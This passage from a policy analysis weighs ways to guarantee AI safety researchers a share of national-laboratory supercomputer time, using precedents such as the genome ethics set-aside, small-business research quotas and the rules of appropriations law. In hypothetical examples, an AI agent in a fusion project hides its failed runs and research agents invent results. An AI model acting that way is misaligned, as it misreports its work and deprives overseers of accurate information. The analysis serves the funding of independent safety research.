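Congress has fixed shares of research spending by law before. Since 1993 the main American agency for genome research has had to spend at least 5 percent on ethical and legal questions. Since 1982 agencies with large research budgets have had to award a set percentage to small companies. Both requirements have remained in force through several changes of administration. The Department of Energy still takes part in the small-business programme. It also had a genome ethics programme, but no law fixed its share of spending, and the department has since closed it.

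### One genome project, two agencies

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, and the Department of Energy led the American part of the Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. In October 1988 James Watson, who directed the NIH effort, announced at a press conference that part of the budget would fund research on the project's effects on society. One fear was that insurers and employers would turn away people with a genetic risk of future illness.

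The NIH genome center first set aside 3 percent of its budget for genome ethics and raised the share to 5 percent in 1991, as Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022) recount in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*. The Department of Energy had no such set-aside until Senator Al Gore told one of its officials at a 1989 hearing that he wanted "a comparable commitment of money". The department then settled on 3 percent.

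By the end of fiscal 1999 the department had spent $18.2 million on genome ethics, compared with more than $58 million at NIH. In 2000 an advisory group recommended that the department expand its one-person ethics staff. The list of ethics grants in the U.S. Department of Energy's *HGP Research Area* stops at 2001. The department helped NIH set up four ethics research centers in 2004 and later ended its own programme. Dolan and colleagues don't say when it ended, and a programme that small could have wound down without an announcement.

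By then the NIH share was law. The U.S. Code requires the director of what is now the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) to set aside "not less than 5 percent" of the money appropriated for the institute's purposes for proposals on the ethical and legal issues of genome research. If too few acceptable ethics proposals arrive in a given year, the director can waive the minimum for them only by certifying the shortage to one House committee and one Senate committee. The provision has no end date, and Congress kept the percentage unchanged when it updated the institute's name in the text in 2007.

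The law probably explains much of the difference between the two agencies, but the end of the genome project also contributed. NIH had turned its genome center into a permanent institute in 1997, so the 5 percent still had a budget to apply to, while the department's share was tied to the project. A safety reservation tied to Frontier alone would have the same weakness, while 5 percent of the time on all the Office of Science's open machines would be more like the institute's share.

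### How the minimum worked

Ethics spending at the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) rose from $1.57 million in fiscal 1990 to $23.5 million in 2023, according to the institute's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). That is a fifteenfold increase, or roughly sixfold after inflation. The money grew with the institute's budget, so nobody had to argue for each increase.

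The institute also treated the minimum as a target. From 2018 to 2021 it spent between 5.1 and 5.4 percent of its outside research budget on ethics. Anyone negotiating a minimum share of node-hours for safety can therefore expect to get about that share and not much more.

The institute calculates the 5 percent from its extramural budget, which pays for research by outsiders such as universities. The statute refers more broadly to money appropriated for the institute's purposes. Under the narrower reading, ethics receives $5 million less for every $100 million that the institute spends on its own laboratories and staff. That reading is defensible, since the law concerns funding for proposals, but a set-aside's value can depend heavily on which budget the percentage applies to.

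The ethics set-aside also cost everyone else little. Genome scientists questioned early on whether ethics was a good use of the project's money, but it received only 5 percent. Some participants considered the share a political tax that Watson was willing to pay.

### Money without much influence

Watson seems to have wanted the ethics programme partly for protection. "It kept us from being attacked," he said, according to *Grand Challenges in Global Health*. Lori Andrews, a law professor who had left the programme after a dispute, recalled him saying he had wanted a group that "would talk and talk and never get anything done". She isn't a neutral witness, but her account is consistent with his own remark.

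The dispute involved a working group of outside experts that advised both agencies and had started developing policy, for example on health insurance. Early in 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioral genetics. Andrews, who chaired the group, resigned and accused the NIH center of interfering with its budget and public positions. Collins denied preventing the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy needed some limits.

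Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy then commissioned a review. In December 1996 the Joint NIH/DOE Committee concluded that the working group's task was too broad for any single body and that two gene-mapping agencies were the wrong place to make national policy. It also reported serious concerns about the group's resources and independence. The committee recommended leaving the research grants where they were and assigning policy work to a new advisory committee under the health secretary. The remaining members of the working group resigned, and its advisory role had ended by 1997.

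The grants continued because the 1993 law required the center to fund proposals. But the law didn't require anyone to respond to the research. It also didn't mention a working group, so the people who most wanted to influence policy had no legal protection.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a programme inside the genome project couldn't criticise the project independently, according to *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*. The 1996 committee thought the research had to stay inside the project to keep a realistic connection with the science. They could both be right, because ethicists close to the laboratories hear about new techniques early but also depend on the laboratories' goodwill.

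NHGRI says the research added momentum to the 2008 law against genetic discrimination and informed the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling that naturally occurring genes can't be patented. Dolan and colleagues, whose affiliations include a center funded by the set-aside, more cautiously call the research an "upstream contributor" to such decisions. The discrimination law came 18 years after the programme began, which would be a very long delay for policy on AI models that companies replace every few months.

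Dolan and colleagues think it would be a mistake to require ethics research to show a direct effect on policy. They want funders to decide who is responsible for turning findings into policy and, if that is the researchers' job, to train and support them.

The same problem could easily arise with node-hours. Suppose a safety team uses its 3.3 million node-hours on Frontier to show that an AI agent in a fusion project hides its failed runs. A law like the one for genome ethics would guarantee the team's hours for the next year, but the fusion project could keep using the agent unchanged. To influence the project, the team would need another rule, perhaps one requiring the project's managers to reply in writing before they use the agent again. The team would also need the right to publish without approval from the officials running Genesis.

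A fixed share of funding doesn't fully protect the choice of research subjects. In April 2025, health department layoffs eliminated the communications office of the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), according to Contingent Magazine's *The Losses*. NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026) says that a year later staff couldn't update the institute's website and didn't know whether it would keep one. The ethics grants survived, and NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research* (2026) proposed only minor changes to their main calls for proposals. But the institute's advisers said researchers needed clearer definitions to align their work with the administration's priorities, especially for research on health disparities. A reservation of computing time for AI safety could likewise keep all its node-hours while officials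 shifted them from research on deception by AI models toward network defense.

### A percentage for small companies

Congress created the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) in 1982. Agencies with extramural research budgets of $100 million or more must now set aside 3.2 percent for small companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). The Small Business Technology Transfer programme (STTR), which dates from 1992, supports small companies working with research institutions. Agencies with extramural budgets of at least $1 billion must set aside another 0.45 percent for it. An agency with a $2 billion extramural research budget would therefore set aside $64 million for SBIR and $9 million for STTR.

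The 1982 law phased in the SBIR share, starting at a fraction of 1 percent and reaching 1.25 percent within a few years. By 1998 it was 2.5 percent, according to *Federal Research*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Other recipients of research money accept an increase more easily when it comes in small steps. For example, if an agency's research budget grows by 3 percent in a year and the small-business share rises by a tenth of a percentage point, everyone else still gets more money.

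A safety reservation could grow in the same way. It might start at 1 percent of Frontier, or about 670,000 node-hours, and rise by one percentage point a year. The first year's share would be roughly the size of an average INCITE project's allocation. Safety teams would have time to adapt their code before the reservation grew, so they would be less likely to waste hours.

The small-business programmes have a much larger constituency than genome ethics. In fiscal 2022 agencies awarded $4.4 billion through SBIR and $662 million through STTR. The total was more than 200 times what the genome institute spent on ethics the following year. The two programmes have paid more than $81 billion to over 34,000 companies since 1982, according to the University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law* (2026). Those companies have a strong reason to call their representatives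 if the money stops.

AI safety researchers are more like the ethicists than the small businesses. The genome institute has funded over 600 ethics projects in 35 years, and in 2020 it spent 18 percent of its ethics budget, about $4 million, on training. This funding gradually created a profession that would notice if the set-aside disappeared. Reserving only computing time would build a constituency more slowly, because node-hours can't be used to pay a doctoral student's salary.

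### Who checks the percentage

Each agency has to report to the Small Business Administration (SBA) on how it calculates its extramural budget and how much it spends on the programmes. The SBA reports to Congress. GAO has audited the arrangement repeatedly, partly because the law that renewed the programmes in 2011 required it to.

GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2017) found that nine of the 11 agencies in SBIR submitted the necessary data for fiscal 2015, and that eight of those met the legal minimum. The Defense Department and the Environmental Protection Agency didn't submit the data, so GAO couldn't tell whether they had complied. Only five of the 11 agencies sent in their calculation methods on time. By May 2017 the SBA still hadn't given Congress its report for 2015.

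Later results were worse. *Analysis shows only four in 10 civilian agencies compliant* (Ballard, 2021) described an SBA report that found most agencies had missed the required minimums in 2018. Differences in how GAO and the SBA measured compliance could explain part of the change, but an agency can evidently fall short without losing its programme or attracting much attention.

Reporting node-hours would be far simpler. A computing center's software records how many nodes each job uses and for how long, so a laboratory could publish a monthly total for safety research almost automatically and would have little excuse for reporting late. The difficult part would be deciding which jobs count as safety research and what total to compare them with.

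### Shrinking the base and relabelling the work

An agency can meet a percentage requirement without spending more by shrinking the total the percentage applies to. Under the small-business law, that total is extramural research spending, and agencies have to decide what to exclude from it. For fiscal 2014, GAO found that six of the 11 agencies hadn't fully listed their exclusions, hadn't fully explained them, or both. The SBA had done little to catch such problems because it hadn't checked whether it was collecting enough information to analyse the agencies' methods, a failure GAO had found in an earlier audit.

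Some miscalculations favor small companies, so not every one is an attempt to avoid the quota. A 1997 audit at the National Science Foundation found more than $100 million of costs that didn't belong in the base, according to GAO testimony also titled *Federal Research*. At 2.5 percent, an error of that size would have given small companies about $2.5 million too much.

To solve the problem, the Defense Department proposed a different calculation to Congress in March 2019. It told GAO that the change would bring it into compliance with the law while making "no effective change" to the amounts it had to spend. The department may well have been spending enough all along, but outsiders couldn't check that under the old formula.

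The choice of base would matter at least as much for a reservation for AI safety. The table shows INCITE and ALCC at their maximum shares, and each of its four promises could truthfully be called "5 percent of Frontier's research time".

| Base | Size (million node-hours) | Safety's 5 percent (million node-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| All of Frontier's time | 67 | 3.3 |
| INCITE and ALCC | 60 | 3.0 |
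| INCITE only | 40 | 2.0 |
| ALCC only | 20 | 1.0 |

The other way to meet a quota cheaply is relabelling, in which an agency leaves the base unchanged and counts work it was going to do anyway. SBIR is fairly well protected against this because a company's size is much easier to check than a project's purpose. An agency can still choose research topics it would have paid for anyway, but the money reaches small companies, which is a large part of what Congress wanted.

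Ethics is easier to relabel because research on how to win people's trust serves both ethics and recruitment. The genome institute needs thousands of people to volunteer for its studies and accept genetic tests. Dolan and colleagues suspect that an updated review might find many funded projects designed to recruit the public to the institute's cause, and gaps in research critical of genome science, but they hadn't done that review. The institute has since analysed its whole ethics portfolio, including the topics and gaps, and its staff have discussed where to publish the results.

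Relabeling existing work as AI safety would be at least as easy. The AuroraGPT team, which describes its planned chat interfaces as "aligned", has 3 million node-hours on Aurora for 2026. If ALCC's 16 million node-hours on Aurora are 30 percent of the machine's time, a 5 percent safety reservation there would be about 2.7 million node-hours. Argonne could fill that reservation by counting AuroraGPT as safety research, without running any additional safety experiments.

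A stricter definition would help, but one that excluded all research that also improves models' performance would exclude much useful safety work. The laboratory could instead publish a list of the projects it counts as safety work, with a sentence on what each would reveal about a model's failures, so that outsiders could discount the doubtful ones. Recording how much safety work the laboratory was doing before the reservation began would also help, because it would keep old projects from being counted as new.

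### Six months without legal authority

Unlike the genome ethics share, the small-business programmes are authorised by Congress only for fixed periods, the last of which ended on September 30, 2025. The House had unanimously passed a simple one-year extension that month. According to SBTC (2025), Senator Ed Markey asked the Senate on the final day to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The attempt failed, and the programmes lapsed on October 1.

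Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) reports that agencies then stopped making new awards. The lapse froze billions of dollars across the government. Before the deadline, the Senate Small Business Committee had warned that around 1,500 companies could lose over $1.2 billion in funding from NIH alone. The committee had reason to make the danger sound serious, and its estimate covered either a lapse or a permanent end, but a six-month delay can still badly hurt a company with few other sources of cash.

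Disagreements over reform delayed renewal of the programmes, which still had support in Congress. In March 2026 the Senate renewed them by voice vote and the House by 345 votes to 41, according to IEDC's *Congress Reauthorizes the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR)* (2026). President Trump signed the bill on April 13, extending the programmes to September 30, 2031. Zhang (2026), in *Congress Passes Small Business Research Reauthorization*, called the bill a compromise. It tightens checks on companies' foreign connections and requires agencies to limit how many proposals a company can submit each year.

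An expiry date therefore gives bargaining power to anyone who wants changes, even when almost nobody wants the programme to end. But it has some benefit, since the 2011 renewal led to several GAO audits that Congress might never have had a reason to request under a permanent law.

A lapse would do more lasting damage to a reservation of node-hours than to one of money, because an agency can keep some unspent money and award it later but cannot recover hours a computer has already run. If the authority for a 3.3 million node-hour reservation lapsed for six months, safety researchers would lose about 1.65 million node-hours. Oak Ridge would give that time to other scientists, who would have good reason to oppose giving the hours back because their projects would be under way when the authority returned. A clause continuing the existing share until Congress voted on a new one would prevent most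 of this damage.

Safety researchers would have a greater need than small companies for a clause that keeps their set-aside from expiring. It took thousands of companies and large majorities in both chambers six months to restore the small-business programme, which is worth about $5 billion a year. The genome ethicists have never had to campaign for renewal, because their law doesn't expire, and they would probably have found it much harder.

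## What kept a reservation in place and what undid it

Ten earlier reservations of money or computing give some idea of which promises last. The table lists the instrument that created each one, such as a statute or a public statement.

| Reservation | Instrument | Who could undo it | What displaced it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE's share of the open machines | Office of Science policy | The Office of Science | Nothing so far | Grew from 10% in 2004 to up to 60% |
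| INCITE's early-career track, 10% of its time | Programme policy | INCITE's managers | Nothing so far | Running since 2022 |
| Open science on Venado | Laboratory statements and shared funding | Los Alamos and NNSA | AI work for the weapons laboratories | The whole machine left open research |
| Tuolumne, El Capitan's open sibling | A separate purchase | NNSA | Nothing so far | Still open, at a tenth of El Capitan's speed |
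| Safety theme of the NAIRR pilot | The wording of one call | The pilot's organisers | General access to AI computing | Faded after the first call |
| The British safety institute's priority on public machines | Government announcements | Ministers | Nothing visible | Renewed, but without a number |
| A fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing | Company announcement | OpenAI's executives | Other teams' requests | Safety team closed within a year |
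| 5% of genome research money at NIH for ethics | Statute without an end date | Congress | Nothing so far | In force since 1993 |
| 3% of the Energy Department's genome money for ethics | Department decision | The department | The end of the genome project | Programme closed |
| 3.2% of agencies' outside research money for small companies | Statute with an end date | Congress, by not renewing it | A dispute over reforms | Lapsed for six months, then renewed |

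### Where the cases agree and conflict

The reservation ended or faded in four cases: Venado, the NAIRR theme, OpenAI's pledge and the Energy Department's ethics money. In each case, the people running the programme could drop the reservation without any outsider's consent. All but the ethics money failed within about a year, so a safety reservation would need protective rules from the start. Officials who plan to add them later may not get the chance.

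INCITE has lasted much longer even though the Office of Science can change its share without anyone else's consent, probably because so many of the laboratories' usual users benefit from it. Requiring outside consent for changes matters most when the people who control a computer gain little from the reservation, as would be true of much safety research.

The genome project comes closest to a controlled comparison. The share that Congress wrote into law outlasted a similar one at the Energy Department, though it also helped that NIH's genome center was permanent.

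The cases conflict on whether a promise of computing needs to specify an amount. OpenAI specified one, and its safety team still received less than it was promised. A new British government renewed its predecessor's promise, which specified no amount, but that promise may have lasted because it is so easy to keep. Specifying an amount helps mainly when outsiders can check whether it was delivered and object if it wasn't.

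Political support doesn't predict the outcomes very well either. Small companies have far more of it than genome ethicists do, yet only the small-business programme lapsed, because the law authorising it had an end date.

Ten cases are too few to settle much. Reservations that ended quietly leave few records, so the table probably overstates how long reservations last.

### Instruments from weakest to strongest

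The next table lists seven ways to promise safety researchers 5 percent of Frontier, or about 3.3 million node-hours a year. It ranks them by how hard it would be for one official to give the hours to someone else. The costs are rough estimates based on the earlier figure of $13 million a year for equivalent commercial computing.

| Instrument | Who can reverse it | How fast | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
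| Announcement | The official who made it, or a successor | The same day | Almost none |
| Facility policy | The facility's director | Days or weeks | Half of Frontier's discretionary time |
| Reserved track in INCITE or ALCC | The programme's managers | At the next yearly call | About three large INCITE awards a year |
| Contract with a paying sponsor | Either party, under its terms | At the end of the notice period | Up to about $13 million a year |
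| Line or minimum in an appropriation | Congress | Within a year | About $13 million a year, and a yearly campaign |
| Percentage in statute | Congress | Usually years | A long campaign, and less flexibility |
| Separate machine with its own charter | Whoever the charter names | Slowly, but all at once | About $30 million to buy, plus power and staff |

Announcing a commitment gives critics a figure to quote, even though anyone in charge can still abandon the commitment. The five senators could ask OpenAI about its 20 percent commitment only because the company had published it.

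The director could set the 5 percent by facility policy and begin providing hours within weeks, but the director answers to officials who also want Genesis to succeed.

A reserved track adds outside reviewers, a public list of winners and researchers who already hold awards. It would need about 8 percent of INCITE's time on Frontier, less than the early-career track gets, or about 17 percent of ALCC's. INCITE could therefore make room for it more easily, though its rules would have to allow much smaller projects.

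A contract would require the laboratory to provide the hours to a sponsor who pays for them. The sponsor could be a charity or, if it had the money, the government's testing center. After Venado, a sponsor would want the contract to specify the hours, the notice period and what happens if the machine moves.

The Congressional Research Service's *Regular Appropriations Acts* explains that a federal agency generally can't use one year's money to buy a continuing service that it will receive after the money expires. Window washing is one example, and computing time is probably another, since each hour is useful by itself. To reserve computing for several years, a federal sponsor would then need money that lasts for several years, or would have to sign again every year. An agency can, however, use a single year's money for a grant that runs for several years. It could give a university team a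 five-year grant and let the team buy its own computing, but then the hours might not come from a national laboratory.

A separate machine needs a charter stating what it is for, who governs it and who must agree before its purpose changes. Tuolumne, the nearest existing model, doesn't appear to have one. The $30 million in the table is 5 percent of Frontier's price, but small machines may cost more per unit of computing. Over a six-year life, the purchase would cost $5 million a year. Electricity would add about $1 million a year, assuming 1.5 megawatts at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even after paying a modest staff, a separate machine might therefore be cheaper than renting.

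### Limits on moving money

How well a line in an appropriation protects a programme's money depends on how Congress writes it. Congress gives most agencies their money in large accounts, each covering several programmes. *Transfer and Reprogramming of Appropriations* (Riccard and Fiorentino, 2023) explains that an agency can generally move money between programmes in the same account unless a statute restricts it. Budget officials call this reprogramming. Moving money to a different account is a transfer, which requires specific legal authority.

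If Congress put $13 million for safety computing in the Office of Science's account, NNSA couldn't take the money without transfer authority. But the Office of Science could move it to a Genesis project in the same account unless Congress had restricted such moves.

The 2026 appropriations act shows how strict those restrictions can be. The Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams and canals in western states, can't use reprogramming to eliminate a programme in its main water account. It generally needs approval from both chambers' appropriations committees to move more than 15 percent of the money in any programme with $2 million or more. A similar rule for node-hours would let officials take about 500,000 of the 3.3 million safety hours without approval. Officials might also treat committee approval as optional, since the Justice Department has questioned whether the Constitution lets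 committees veto spending that Congress has already enacted.

### Report language and binding text

Appropriations committees also tell agencies, in written reports, how to divide their money. Agencies usually comply, but these reports aren't law, because Congress doesn't vote on them and the president doesn't sign them.

The Congressional Research Service describes a case that began in 2013, when Congress gave the FBI $500,000 to review how it had carried out the 9/11 Commission's recommendations. Instructions to report the results and consider new evidence about the attacks were in a statement accompanying the act. Plaintiffs later sued because they thought the FBI's report had ignored some of that evidence. The court rejected the claim because the act itself funded a review but did not require a report. An instruction to Oak Ridge to give safety researchers 5 percent of Frontier would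 be equally hard to enforce if it appeared only in a committee report.

Congress can make such instructions binding by referring to them in the act itself. In 2024, the act required the Energy Department to follow a table of amounts in the accompanying statement. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026) concluded that those amounts had the force of law. The Justice Department had accepted in a 2019 court brief that the Energy Department couldn't spend money on programmes missing from a similar table. Funding for safety research would therefore be much better protected if it were listed in the table than if it were mentioned elsewhere in the same document.

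The department may not have followed the 2024 table, which still applied in 2025. It reported a 2025 amount of $488 million for geothermal technology, but the table allowed $118 million. Its spending commitments also appear to exceed the limits for some lines in five accounts, including the Office of Science's. GAO couldn't tell whether this broke the law, because the department might have used money left over from earlier years. Neither the department nor the White House budget office had answered GAO's questions.

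Members of Congress asked GAO for that decision on July 25, 2025, and GAO issued it on June 4, 2026. Over a period that long, a 5 percent reservation on Frontier would supply about 2.8 million node-hours. A team whose hours had been reassigned would have lost most of a year's computing before it got an answer, and that answer was inconclusive.

Provisions in yearly appropriations acts also expire. Courts presume they last one year unless the text clearly says otherwise, usually with the word "hereafter". One court rejected "hereinafter" as a substitute. Repeating a provision every year doesn't make it permanent, because courts take the repetition as evidence that Congress meant each version to be temporary.

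A percentage set in permanent law does not need yearly renewal, but an appropriations act can suspend it for a year without repealing the law. Congress suspended an enlistment allowance for soldiers this way in the 1930s. Supporters of a percentage for AI safety would still have to check every spending bill for a suspension.

### Stopgap funding

Congress often fails to pass new appropriations on time. A continuing resolution usually fills the gap for a few weeks or months, but sometimes Congress abandons the regular bills and extends the previous year's funding to the end of the fiscal year. It has done this four times since 2000 for at least some agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Full-Year Continuing Resolutions* (2025), the 2025 resolution was the only one of the four to cover all 12 regular bills.

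A full-year stopgap generally keeps the previous year's amounts and conditions, so an existing safety line would continue. A new line would need an "anomaly", an exception written into the stopgap. The president usually sends Congress a list of anomalies he wants, and Congress can add its own.

Getting a new budget line can take a long time. President Biden signed the department's 2024 appropriations on March 9, 2024. Congress then funded nearly all of the department's accounts at the same level through 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*, and followed with another stopgap. The next regular act became law on January 23, 2026. If a safety line had narrowly missed the 2024 act, its supporters would have waited more than 22 months for the next regular one.

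Recent full-year stopgaps have also dropped the previous year's earmarks, meaning money that a member of Congress requests for a particular recipient or place. If a senator from Tennessee requested money specifically for a safety programme at Oak Ridge, it could count as an earmark and be dropped. Money that researchers compete for nationally is not an earmark.

The 2025 stopgap kept the binding table for the Office of Science but exempted three defense accounts, including NNSA's weapons and nonproliferation accounts. A budget line for AI safety in either NNSA account would have lost its legal protection that year, even though the administration wants to increase NNSA's budget more than that of any other part of the department.

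Full-year stopgaps also weaken oversight. Recent ones have come without new committee reports, so it can be unclear what the starting amounts are and when a change is large enough to require notice. The 2025 law told agencies to send Congress their spending plans within 45 days. Two senior Democratic appropriators complained that some plans arrived late and others left out dozens of programmes.

### When the department doesn't spend the money

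A budget line doesn't help safety researchers if the department leaves the money unspent. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, the president can ask Congress to cancel spending, or can delay it for a few reasons, such as preparing for contingencies. He has to notify Congress of any delay, and he can't delay spending just because he dislikes the programme.

GAO's *Department of Energy* (2025) applied this law to a programme that pays for energy improvements at schools. Congress had provided $100 million a year for it. The department delayed awards while it checked whether applications matched the administration's priorities, and had committed only 17 percent of the 2025 money. GAO found that the delay was illegal.

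The decision contrasts the schools programme with a case from 1982, when the Reagan administration wanted to end some fossil fuel research. GAO allowed that because the money came from a lump sum for a broad programme, and the department could spend it on other research in that programme. After an election, the department could similarly end safety research funded from a general computing budget. It would have much less freedom with a budget line that Congress provided only for safety.

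GAO's rulings have limited practical effect. Government Executive (2025) reported that GAO had around 50 such investigations open and that the White House budget office called them "voluminous, burdensome and inappropriately invasive". GAO also relies partly on what agencies tell it. In another decision, GAO (2025) found no violation involving the department's wind energy money because the department said it wasn't withholding any.

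Money with an expiry date is especially vulnerable. A president who asks Congress to cancel spending can freeze the money for 45 days of congressional session. If he asks near the end of the fiscal year, the money can expire before the freeze ends, which is called a pocket rescission. Trump used this tactic on $4.9 billion of foreign aid in 2025 and on more than $800 million of mostly domestic spending in September 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*. Within four days, GAO called the second attempt illegal.

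The Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) argues that presidents face no consequences because the 1974 law doesn't directly address the tactic. The Supreme Court let the 2025 cancellation stand at an early stage of the case, but The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* notes that the court never decided whether the tactic was legal. The court relied heavily on the president's authority over foreign affairs, so domestic research money could fare better, though that is uncertain.

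Congress made the Office of Science's 2024 money available until the department spent it, so it could not expire during a freeze. A budget line for AI safety should be worded the same way.

Node-hours have less legal protection than money. The 1974 law covers budget authority, which is the legal power to commit federal funds. If Oak Ridge spent Frontier's whole operating budget but gave the safety hours to chemists, it probably wouldn't violate that law. Congress could bar the department from spending money to run Frontier unless safety researchers received their 5 percent. This would be legally stronger, but shutting down Frontier is such an extreme penalty that officials might doubt anyone would enforce it. A milder condition could bar the department from adding new Genesis projects to the machine until it had made up the missing hours.

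### Four stress tests

The table shows how a 5 percent reservation would probably fare under each instrument. The entries are judgements based on the cases and budget rules above.

| Instrument | A year of stopgap funding | Genesis asks for the hours | The machine moves to a classified network | The machine retires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Continues if officials still want it | Lost | Lost | Lapses |
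| Facility policy | Continues | Probably lost | Lost | The director decides again |
| INCITE or ALCC track | Continues | Current awards hold, later ones may shrink | Loses only that machine's hours | Probably carries over |
| Contract | Continues if the money is already committed | Holds until it ends | Depends on a replacement clause | Ends unless it names a successor |
| Appropriation | An old line continues, a new one waits | Holds for the year | Money can buy hours elsewhere | Money can buy newer hours |
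| Percentage in statute | Continues | Holds, but officials may relabel work | Becomes 5% of a smaller total | Carries over if it covers all open machines |
| Separate machine | Runs on a flat budget | Holds | Everything lost | Ends without money for a new one |

Stopgap funding threatens the reservation least because Frontier already exists and its staff can keep awarding hours. The operating budget would stay flat while wages and electricity prices rose, so the laboratory might have to run the machine less. If Frontier's yearly supply fell from 67 million node-hours to 60 million, safety's 5 percent share would fall from 3.35 million to 3 million. A programme due to start that year would suffer more because it might have hours but no money to hire anyone.

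The most likely test of a reservation for safety research is a request from Genesis. Suppose some Genesis projects win larger awards in June and the department wants 2 million extra node-hours for them. Under a facility policy, the director could take the hours from safety research that week. Under an INCITE or ALCC track, safety teams would already hold awards, and officials would have to interrupt named projects to reclaim the time. They would find it easier to wait and offer safety teams less time the next year.

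An appropriation would make the department ask Congress, but Genesis officials are well prepared to argue their case there. Gil told FedScoop that he had "no bigger priority" than Congress and had been giving committees demonstrations and technical help. The programme's consortium has also grown from about 40 organisations in July 2026 to around 70. Safety researchers would have to compete with Genesis in Congress every year under an appropriation, but much less often under a permanent percentage. A percentage would still tempt officials to relabel Genesis projects as safety research.

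A move to a classified network is unlikely for Frontier, which serves open science, but much more plausible for machines at Los Alamos or Livermore. Reserving a percentage of time across several machines limits how much safety research loses if one of them moves. Five percent of Frontier and Aurora together is about 6 million node-hours. If Frontier left open research, safety would keep about 2.7 million on Aurora, although the two machines' nodes aren't equivalent. A separate safety programme with its own machine would lose all its computing time unless the machine's charter guaranteed a replacement, and a weapons programme might want that machine for its AI hardware.

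Frontier will be retired, and the department expects Discovery to succeed it in 2028. A reservation defined as a percentage of all the open machines would carry over, as INCITE's share has. A contract or charter that names only Frontier would end with it. A separate machine would need new funding every five or six years, and its supporters might have less influence by then.

The separate machine ranks last because no single official can easily reassign it, but it does badly in two of the four tests. A statutory percentage across all open machines does best overall, but it doesn't pay for staff or the AI models that run the experiments, so it would work better alongside an appropriation.

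### Objections to a separate share

Other scientists could reasonably complain if reserved nodes sat idle, and under ALCC's rules the DOE Office of Science would take back some of the unused hours. The best answer is to lend idle nodes to other users and recall them when safety teams need them. Five percent of Frontier is about 490 nodes. If safety teams needed only 300 of them one month, the laboratory could lend the other 190 to jobs that save their progress regularly and can stop at an hour's notice. That would give other users about 139,000 node-hours that month.

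The safety programme would also need some of the lent hours back later, and returning them could disrupt other work. If the programme lent out 1 million node-hours in the first half of the year and reclaimed them all in the second, it would use about 8 percent of Frontier during those later months. A cap on how many hours it can carry forward would prevent larger swings in use. If safety teams couldn't use their share for several years, the facility could reduce that share after explaining the shortage to Congress, much as the genome institute must certify a lack of good ethics proposals.

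Safety research can also make AI more capable. A method that stops a research agent from inventing results makes the agent more useful, and agents that can run alignment experiments can probably run other AI experiments too. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly might therefore oppose giving this work public computing. The effect varies a lot between projects. The safety training that Chen and colleagues tested made models worse at following precise instructions, and evaluations mostly measure abilities a model already has.

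Most of the reserved computing would go to work on open-weight models much smaller than the leading ones, so it would probably add little to what companies already know about building capable systems. Research agents are a harder case. The programme could require each team to measure general abilities before and after its experiments, and let reviewers prefer projects that improve safety more than capability. Because a more honest model is often a better product, the programme shouldn't exclude every project that improves both.

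Some people would rather leave AI safety research to the companies that have the most advanced models. They have a good case, because those companies control access to the models and have far more computing. Anthropic estimates that 6 percent of its research computing goes to safety, which is almost certainly more than the equivalent of 590 H100s that a Frontier reservation would provide.

But companies decide what to study and what to publish, and OpenAI's safety team had to compete with the company's other work for chips. Researchers at a national laboratory could repeat companies' published experiments on open-weight models, report failures that a company might prefer to keep quiet, and develop methods that smaller developers can use. This is a reason to have independent research, though not necessarily a lot of it. The case would be much weaker if companies gave outside researchers secure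 access to their models, enough computing and the right to publish. It would also weaken if results from open-weight models no longer applied to closed ones.

The hardest objection to answer is that safety should be part of every mission. A fusion team knows what its AI agent is supposed to do and can fix a problem as soon as it finds one, while a separate safety group might spend a year studying a failure that nobody in the fusion programme recognises. The Energy Department could require every Genesis project to use 1 percent of its computing to test its own AI system. If the projects shared 6 million node-hours, 60,000 would go to testing, enough for about six of the week-long alignment experiments.

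If testing were left to each project, teams would be checking their own work while trying to meet a deadline. Small tests spread over hundreds of projects would also miss problems that only a large experiment can reveal, and fusion and materials teams have little reason to study whether chatbots deceive people. Teams could stretch the definition of safety testing, as happened with "trustworthy AI" in the NAIRR pilot. Testing within each project makes sense for failures specific to that project, while a separate share of computing time would support work on failures common to many AI systems. If the department could support only one of these, the choice would depend on whether it was more worried about its own scientific agents or about AI models in general.
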